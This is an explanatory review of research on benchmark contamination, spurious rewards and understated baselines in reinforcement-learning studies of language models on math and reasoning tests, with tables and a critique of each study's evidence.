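Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a related problem with the chat template, the fixed layout that marks the user's and the model's turns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had never trained on conversations in that layout, and using it lowered the model's MATH-500 score considerably. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance the model already had without the template. Alibaba's post-trained version of the model, which had learned the layout, gained little from random rewards, and in Shao and colleagues' runs it gained little even from correct ones. Understated starting scores have also inflated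 reported gains in other papers, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined several of them, including *Spurious Rewards*.

A low starting score explains why there was so much room to improve, but not how a model that had only been pre-trained could do so well on MATH-500 once the prompt no longer hurt its performance.

### Finishing questions from memory

Wu and colleagues argue that the model had been trained on the test questions. To check, they gave it only the first part of each question and let it continue. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. They cut the question off before it mentioned 2²⁴. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model, supplied the missing words exactly, worked through the problem and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B completed the text with a different question about divisors.

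The table shows how often each model completed the question word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier contest than AIME) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The two tests at the bottom were newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Llama's results show how rarely a model can guess the ending of a question, and this comparison matters more when less of the question is missing. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and five of the AIME 2025 problems. Llama completed four from 2024 and three from 2025, so a few endings are easy to guess.

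This is strong evidence that Qwen's pre-training text included the questions. The evidence that it also included the answers is weaker. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6% of the time, but a model that remembers the rest of a question can then solve it without remembering the answer. Many of its answers came with full chains of reasoning, which might be remembered solutions or new work. Shao and colleagues also report that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems were changed, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. When the story was changed instead, the model stopped writing code, which suggests that familiar wording had prompted it to do so.

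Results on AIME fit the recall explanation. In Shao and colleagues' runs, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, gains from uninformative rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. But 10.2 points is only about three problems, and all kinds of training brought smaller gains on the 2025 exam. Shao and colleagues suggest that its questions are less similar to Qwen's pre-training text.

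### The arithmetic test

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if random rewards worked because Qwen was good at mathematics, they should also work on problems the model could not have seen. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions out of whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Each expression takes 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

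The answers are often long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so a pass-or-fail reward would nearly always be zero. The researchers used a graded one instead. If a is the model's answer and b is the true value, then

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. For a true value of 10, an answer of 10.5 earns 0.725 and an answer of 12 earns 0.4.

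Correct rewards steadily improved the model, until its typical answer scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before training. Random rewards made the training unstable and brought small gains at most, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Reversing the rewards, so that better answers earned less, quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination rather than mathematical ability explains the gains on MATH-500.

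The experiment shows only that random rewards do not improve this model at every kind of mathematics. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than exposure. Long arithmetic requires many exact calculations in a row, while a competition problem requires finding an approach. Writing code without running it may help a model organise a competition problem but not calculate the decimals of a ten-step expression. The training problems and the type of reward also differed. Any of these differences could have removed the gain, even if none of the MATH-500 questions had leaked.

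Wu and colleagues add that random rewards changed the model's MATH-500 answers much less than its arithmetic answers, which they take as a sign that it was recalling the MATH-500 answers. The overlap between answers before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic. This comparison has the same weakness, because one early slip in a long calculation changes every number after it.

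A better control would use new competition problems in the style of MATH-500. LiveMathBench comes closer to this, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's score on it improved slightly after training with uninformative rewards. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

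### Gains without any sign of a leak

A different team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for a test with no sign of leakage on which random rewards still work. They proposed that the effect depends on how well the model's existing abilities match the task. They measured this match with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model may score poorly on its first attempt and still have a high pass@k, which means it can solve the problems, but unreliably.

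*Mirage or Method?* takes its case from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles meant to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. The table gives the paper's scores for two models on MATH-500 and on two parts of KOR-Bench. The third column gives the results of repeating the test in which models complete questions from their first 60%.

| Model | Test | Completed word for word | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
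|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 21.2% | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Operation | 0% | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Puzzle | 0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KOR-Bench Operation | 0% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KOR-Bench Puzzle | 0% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 15.6% |

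Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Operation puzzles by 26.4 points, 48% of its gain from correct rewards. On MATH-500, the share was 55%. An effect of this size therefore does not require a leak. Llama also gained on Operation, though its MATH-500 score fell, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

That still doesn't show how much of the MATH-500 gain came from leaked items, since two different causes can produce gains of similar size. Part of the Operation gain may also come from formatting. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B only for the right answer format added 10.0 points there, and nobody checked whether a better prompt would have raised the starting score.

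The measure of match is imperfect too. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the researchers had classed as a poor match. It lost 12.5 points on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks they had also classed as a poor match. That loss fits their prediction, but a reader could not have guessed it from the starting scores, because the model started at 45.2% on BBH, well above its starting score on Operation.

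### Looking inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of recall in the internal workings of a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with uninformative rewards. They first measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As training with incorrect rewards went on, perplexity fell on the right answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the text as a whole. For Llama and OLMo2, it rose on both. Yan and colleagues interpret this to mean that the training strengthened a shortcut from question to stored answer at the expense of general language skill.

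Next they traced the shortcut to particular layers, the successive stages of calculation in a model. They copied parts of the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and the results suggested that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20. When they restored the old weights in part of these layers in the trained model, its accuracy on a group of MATH-500 problems that they called leaked fell from 98% to 86%. Its accuracy on problems it had solved all along barely changed.

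They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but real improvement, a better answer format or luck could produce the same change. In the experiment on layers 18 to 20, the model solved 78% of the leaked group before this training, although the label was meant for problems it got wrong at that stage. The model must already have been able to solve many of these problems.

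In their most useful experiment, the researchers tested individual successes. A detector used activity in layer 19 to flag questions that looked leaked, and the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons linked to the shortcut for those questions only. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention turned 19 of the 128 back into failures. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and none of 100 problems from LiveMathBench.

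Nineteen problems are 3.8% of MATH-500, while the 128 newly solved ones are 25.6%. If all 19 were cases of recall, this method has confirmed recall for about a seventh of the new successes. The true share could be higher, because Yan and colleagues found that the shortcut is spread over more of the model than they suppressed. It could also be lower if halving those neurons interferes with ordinary reasoning on such problems. The unchanged scores on the newer tests don't rule out such interference, because the intervention never ran on them. A cruder version that acted on every question had no consistent effect on a leak-free test, which is some evidence against it.

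The researchers also repeated the test of unfinished questions on Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model, and found the same signs of memorised questions.

### Newer results from OLMo

The most informative replication so far uses OLMo-2, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a checkpoint from the end of pre-training with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding selected high-quality and task-focused text. They tested both on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

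They trained both checkpoints 16 times each on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the training material was identical, the difference must come from the checkpoints. Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how many wrong answers are randomly rewarded, cannot account for this difference.

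In another experiment, they replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. The best of 32 runs with random rewards raised a checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. This suggests that the gains came from habits the instruction triggers, such as reasoning in steps and finishing in the right format. The successful runs could not have learned answers to problems, because the training contained no problems. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

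The best runs overstate the typical effect. When the later checkpoint trained on answers from the earlier one, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points.

Newly generated problems rule out memorised answers, but the model may still have been trained on many problems of the same kind in the text that the developers added after pre-training. The effect of random rewards also depends on when in its training a model gets them, which may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw so little improvement in OLMo2.

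*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the causes unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations could also all be true. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, there is good evidence of a badly chosen prompt, a helpful habit and memorised questions, but no experiment has yet measured how much of the 21.4-point gain each explains. There is stronger evidence that contamination is not the complete explanation, since random rewards also raised scores on the Operation puzzles and on OLMo's new arithmetic problems.

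### Random rewards as a control

The ICML 2026 summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers check new training methods against runs with uninformative rewards. In the original experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on MATH-500, much less than the 29.1-point total gain from training with correct rewards. On the Operation puzzles, correct rewards beat random ones by 28.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so the model learned a good deal there from being told which answers were right.

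The difference between the gains from correct and random rewards is only a rough estimate of what the model learned from the correct ones. Both kinds of training may fix the same formatting problems, and correct rewards may fix them faster or more completely. Results with random rewards also vary so much between runs that a single run is a poor baseline. These experiments used fairly small models and short problems with one checkable answer, so they give no estimate for large agents that repair software or search the web.

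A benchmark may also be contaminated even if random rewards don't raise a model's score on it. Suppose the model has partly memorized an answer and produces it in two attempts out of 16. Random rewards wouldn't consistently reinforce those two attempts, but rewards for correct answers would, and the rise in the score would look like learning. To measure how much of a gain comes from such recall, researchers need to know which test questions the model has seen, which they can control by adding test questions to its training data themselves.

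## Experiments that put test questions into the training data

To measure what exposure to test questions adds to a score, researchers can train the same model with and without those questions in otherwise identical data and compare the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, did this with five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and one science benchmark, GPQA Diamond. They randomly selected half of each benchmark's questions, 622 in all, and had a strong reasoning model write a solution to each. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary examples, once without the test questions and once with three copies of each. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used 30,000 ordinary examples and nine copies. The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks.

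| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.2% | 14.7% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning with test questions | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with test questions | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Fine-tuning with test questions, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 41.7% |

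Without the clean run for comparison, fine-tuning would seem to have improved Qwen by 20 points. The test questions account for 8.8 of those points, or about 44% of the apparent gain. They raised scores on all six benchmarks, by 6.5 to 11.7 points, so a lucky result on one small test does not explain the difference. For Llama, they account for 29% of the apparent gain, partly because clean fine-tuning helped that model more.

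Some of the 8.8 points may have come from practice rather than recall, because the contaminated run had 1,866 extra examples in the style of the tests. A third run with 1,866 similar problems from other sources would have separated the two effects.

### Exposure during reinforcement learning

Test questions made much less difference when they were added to reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained the cleanly fine-tuned models with GRPO for one pass over 4,096 maths problems, with or without two copies of each planted test question. Qwen scored 0.8 points lower with the test questions and Llama 2.2 points higher, and the researchers found no significant effect from such a short run. A likely reason is that GRPO, unlike fine-tuning, did not give the models written solutions to learn from.

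Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found the same thing by a different route. Many benchmarks come with a training set for practice and a separate test set. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each and scored both copies on the test set. If T is the score after training on the test set and P the score after training on the practice questions, their "Oracle Performance Gap" is

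(T − P) / T

The experiments compared scores with and without test questions in the training data, using two Qwen2.5 models and four benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the gap between the two scores was between −0.8% and 1.1% in all eight comparisons. On MATH, the larger model scored 74.0% in both cases. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap ranged from 5% to 36%.

The fine-tuning results in this comparison are weaker evidence than they appear, because fine-tuning itself lowered the larger model's score. The model solved 68.8% of MATH before any of this training, 42.0% after imitating solutions from the training set, and 64.2% after imitating the test answers, so the leaked answers made up for only part of the loss.

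Chen and colleagues conclude from the vanishing gap that unseen test questions no longer measure how well a model generalises. A more modest explanation for MATH is that a short training run mostly strengthens what the model can already do, so the choice of training problems matters little. A tenth of the MATH training set was enough to reach 73.6%. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a tenth of the training set brought almost no gain, so this explanation doesn't cover every case. Qwen2.5's pre-training data also probably included many MATH questions, in which case the test wasn't really new to either copy of the model. But the gap was similarly small for a Llama model and for medical and logic questions, so earlier exposure is unlikely to be the main reason.

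A small gap also doesn't show that a model has gained a broad skill, because the practice and test questions come from the same source. When the researchers split MATH by difficulty, models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, although their average scores were close to those of models trained on hard problems.

### Practice on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied practice with a kind of question rather than exposure to the questions themselves. They regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes models hard to compare. They tested 56 models that had only been pre-trained on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and fitted this equation to the scores:

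A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the level at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer significant. When the researchers trained only some copies of the older models on practice questions, those copies gained a lead much like the newer models' lead. Training all the copies further removed it.

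Memorised questions would not easily explain this pattern or the result of a further experiment. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no unusual lead when scored by the probability they assigned to each possible answer. An unusual lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in the original format too.

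The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Working through 600,000 maths problems teaches some mathematics as well as exam technique, so the newer models may have learned that mathematics earlier. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend giving models equal practice as a default step in benchmarking. This could also help explain a claimed post-training gain. If the gain disappears once the earlier checkpoint has had the same practice, familiarity with the task is a likely cause.

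### Near-duplicates

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 3's published training data for near-duplicates of test items. They counted any problem that would teach a model to solve a test item as a near-duplicate of it. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces, one of LiveCodeBench's sources. No single one of the usual text filters caught more than 6.5% of these near-duplicates.

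The definition is broad enough that one of the MBPP matches is a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code probably contains one. A model that learns to flatten lists this way has learned to program in the ordinary way, so the 100% figure is not a leak rate in the usual sense.

The researchers split MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning puzzles told as stories, into halves and fine-tuned OLMo 3 on near-duplicates of one half. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. Training on exact copies had almost the same effect. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely helped, so a shared topic was not enough to produce the gain.

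Since both halves improved equally, comparing seen and unseen questions would not have revealed the contamination, despite a gain of 20 points. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because scores on a related test, TrueDetective, did not improve. But OLMo 3 scored close to guessing on TrueDetective before and after training, so that test could hardly have shown an improvement. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model learned a more general skill. Near-duplicates of logic-grid puzzles did not help, and one version made the model worse.

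They also tested a level of contamination they consider realistic, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near-duplicates of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, OLMo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than after clean training. For OLMo 3, more than half of that difference came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The contamination level is also debatable, because it is based on the duplicate rate for MBPP, where duplicates are common, while the search found none for MuSR.

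Rewriting the test questions is a common check for memorisation, but it can fail. In *CleanScore* (2026), deliberately leaking multiple-choice questions raised a model's accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 points on rewritten versions, so the check would have missed the leak. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on text that included copies of the MATH test, and the gains vanished when they changed either the wording or the numbers. Those models had at most 344 million weights and could solve almost no MATH problems without the leaked copies. They had to reproduce whole solutions from memory, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only a letter.

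### Forgetting and resurfacing

Later training can reduce the effect of leaked test questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued pre-training on fresh text, their contaminated models became worse at predicting the MATH solutions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) is an earlier study of the same question, limited to exact copies and pre-training.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied how post-training changes the effect of leaked test questions. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens, and put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion. Scores jumped soon after the exposure, but by the end of this pre-training the contaminated models were about level with clean ones. After both groups received the same clean post-training, the contaminated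 models led by more than two points in most cases, and by about four at most.

The test questions were in the pre-training data but not the post-training data, yet part of their effect on scores appeared only after post-training. Comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training would therefore wrongly attribute that part to post-training.

The effect is small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at a score of 60% the margin of error for an unpaired difference is about 3.7 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. The main evidence is the pattern across models. The contaminated models led only on the leaked tests after fine-tuning, but after GRPO they also had a smaller lead on related tests that had not leaked. They may therefore have learned something from the leaked problems that applies more widely.

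### Looking for exposure in a finished model

When nobody has planted test questions, the most direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which takes every 50-character stretch of a test item that starts at a new word and counts how many appear in the training text. An item is labeled clean if fewer than 20% appear, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. The filter in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, instead takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and drops any training example that contains half of them. Its developers acknowledge that such filters cannot rule out every leak.

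Some developers now add a language model as a judge to catch paraphrases. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples. These made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar comparison of 1,535 training tasks with AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Tau2-Bench's airline and retail tasks, among others. Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks because most developers keep their training data private.

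A benchmark's makers can also put a marker, or canary, in its files. This is a unique string that would not occur anywhere else, so a model that reproduces it has probably trained on text that contained it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same marker in its public files and on its private questions, and its detection method also accepts near matches, since a model may get a character wrong. Reproducing the marker doesn't show whether the model learned any answers. Failing to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the questions, because people may copy a question to another site without the marker.

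Other tests measure the probability a model assigns to an item. Training on a text raises this probability, so an unusually high value may be a sign of exposure, but it may also mean that the text is simple or formulaic. Some tests therefore use only the least probable words, and others compare the model with a reference model.

Researchers grade these tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect test scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. On Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model, the simplest probability test scored 75%, and the best test that used a reference model scored 89%. Such tests are much worse at telling seen items from unseen ones after reinforcement learning.

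Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, built a test to detect whether a model saw a question during reinforcement learning. They ask the model to solve a problem, then to solve it in a different way, and compare how its uncertainty rises and falls in the two answers. If the patterns are similar, the model may have trained on the problem. The method scored about 70% on Qwen2.5-7B. For a single AIME paper with 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, a test that guessed at random would score between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases, so a real signal of that strength would be hard to confirm.

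The strongest evidence of contamination comes from models that write out test items that were not in their prompts. Wu and colleagues asked models to finish a question, which gives away part of the item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) instead gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and searched the output for other items from the same test. An item counted only if the complete question and reference answer matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pre-trained model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%.

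Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%. This 16.6-point drop doesn't measure the effect of contamination, because the adjustment can remove too much or too little. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, although a capable model could solve many of those exercises without having seen them. It also leaves full credit for items that a model may have learned from but never writes out.

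The researchers also looked for leaks in post-trained agents, using Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent rules from the hidden tests in its work on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In one task, which asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though they are not in the instructions. The model could have guessed them, because vocal ranges are standard textbook material.

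*LeakScale* (2026) distinguishes whether a model has seen an item from how much that changed its score, because a model can train on an item and learn nothing useful from it. The researchers plant associations that nobody could work out by reasoning, so only exposure can explain a correct answer. This gives a clean measurement for the planted items, but models can answer real benchmark questions by reasoning as well as by recall.

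### How much the dose matters

The results depend heavily on how many questions experimenters plant, how often they repeat them and when. In Schaeffer and colleagues' pre-training runs, up to ten copies of the MATH test made little difference to the score, while about 100 copies took it close to the maximum. Kocyigit and Yildirim saw scores jump immediately with five copies in larger models that could already do some mathematics. Wang and colleagues planted half of every benchmark, with full solutions, in a small fine-tuning set. This is far heavier contamination than a few copies in a pre-training corpus, so their 44% figure can't serve as a general correction for published gains.

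Chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. In *CleanScore*, four runs of the same model differed by 8 to 9 points on the leaked wording. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dose.

Most of these models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and their reinforcement learning was short. Larger models may memorise more, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the same number of copies helped their larger models more. Longer reinforcement learning could also strengthen partly memorised answers that a short run does not affect. The planted items were mostly maths problems, puzzles and short programming exercises, so the results are weak evidence of how much a model would gain from training on a SWE-bench repair or a BrowseComp answer.

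If a developer knows how many questions leaked, it can calculate the most that recall could have added to a model's score. Suppose Nvidia had not removed the examples that matched 6.0% of its benchmark questions, and its model had memorised all the answers. A model that already solved 60% of the questions would have gained at most 2.4 points, assuming the leaked ones were of average difficulty. The possible gain on a single benchmark can be much larger. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles in OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning data, an error the developers have since fixed. For a model that solved 37% of the puzzles, the same calculation gives a gain of up to 31 points. This calculation covers only recall of the leaked questions, and the MuSR experiment shows that near-duplicates can raise scores on the other questions too.

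## Comparing a model with its own earlier versions

A developer might address concerns about leaked questions by comparing its model only with earlier versions of that model. If the versions were trained on the same pre-training text, that text exposed them to the same leaked questions, so subtracting one score from the other should remove the advantage.

A developer comparing two versions of its own model runs both itself, usually with the same tools, and has each version's result on every item, so it can use paired tests. It also knows how the training of the two versions differed. Models from rival companies differ in almost every way, and outsiders know few of the details.

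In practice, developers often change more than the training between versions. And the argument about leaked questions can fail even when they don't.

### When leaked questions cancel out

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's items leaked to both versions and the rest are clean. Then

gain = (1 − c) × (change on clean items) + c × (change on leaked items)

If the model improves by ten points on both groups, the overall gain is ten points whatever c is. The leak therefore cancels out when exposure raises both versions' scores by the same number of points.

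Post-training can change how much a model benefits from having seen test items. Suppose 40% of the items have leaked (c = 0.4), and the first version solves 50% of the clean items and 60% of the leaked ones, for a score of 54%. After training, the model still solves 50% of the clean items but now solves 90% of the leaked ones, which raises its score to 66%. The score has risen 12 points without any improvement in ability. This could happen if reinforcement learning strengthens partly memorized answers, and in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, part of the leak's effect did appear only after post-training.

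A leak can also hide part of a real improvement. Suppose the first version already solves 95% of the leaked items from memory, and training doesn't change that but raises accuracy on clean items from 50% to 70%. The score again rises by 12 points, although the model has improved by 20 points on questions it has never seen.

A newer version's training text may also include test items that the older version's did not, because developers keep adding recent text. For example, students took AIME 2026 early that year, so training text that ends in 2025 cannot include the questions, but text that runs to the summer of 2026 may include all of them with their answers. If this exposure raises the newer version's score by 15 points, all 15 count towards its gain over the older version.

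### Starting scores that were too low

Even without a leak, a gain looks too large if the tester understates the first version's score. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each score with Alibaba's published figures for its Qwen models or with the standardised results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers had understated the starting score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when measured properly.

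The likely causes were ordinary testing mistakes. A tester can lower a score by using the wrong prompt layout, an unsuitable temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words), too short a limit on the answer, or a scoring program that misses correct answers. If training then mainly teaches the model to cope with that test setup, the developer could have got the same gain by fixing the setup.

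*Spurious Rewards* reports a baseline score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Using the higher baseline reduces the gain from correct rewards from 29 points to 14, and the gain from random rewards from 21 points to about 6.

A reader of the analysis objected that this subtraction takes the "before" score from one harness and the "after" score from another. A better harness might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points as well, and the gain would then be as large as the paper had reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu agreed that rerunning both models in one setup would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released. They argued more narrowly that if better settings alone can raise the score, the papers had not shown that reinforcement learning improved reasoning.

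The objection is sound. The 14-point figure is right only if the better harness would not have helped the trained model at all, and the 29-point figure only if it would have helped both models equally, so the true gain probably lies somewhere between. The comparisons with Alibaba's figures are also mismatched, because those figures come from prompts that included a few solved examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not entirely fair to trained models that answered without examples, but reply that training should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

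### Published gains under one harness

Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded models that other teams had trained, along with the models those teams had started from, and tested them all with the same software on the same kind of hardware. They tuned the temperature for each model and averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The table shows some of their results, as percentages before and after training. The first seven models were trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenThinker with supervised fine-tuning.

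| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
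| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions from its large R1 model. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points over it on AIME and two other benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce them. They did reproduce DeepScaleR's gains on both AIME exams.

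Models that had only been pre-trained left more room for improvement. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, measured with the same harness before and after training, so doubtful starting scores do not explain every such gain. But Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9%, higher than either. Open Reasoner Zero was the exception, beating Alibaba's post-trained version of its starting model on both AIME papers and MATH-500.

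The fine-tuned models improved most consistently, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned OpenThinker learned from solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, while the reinforcement-learning models mostly had to improve on their own answers.

The re-evaluation may also be too harsh on some models. It discounts their gains partly because their average scores fall within the range of R1-Distill-1.5B's single-run scores, but averages over ten runs vary much less than single runs do. Hochlehnert and colleagues class STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 as no significant improvement, but the gain is about 2.6 standard errors if reruns are the only source of noise. Their caution may still be right, because the test has only 30 questions and STILL-3 gained just 1.7 points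 on AIME 2025.

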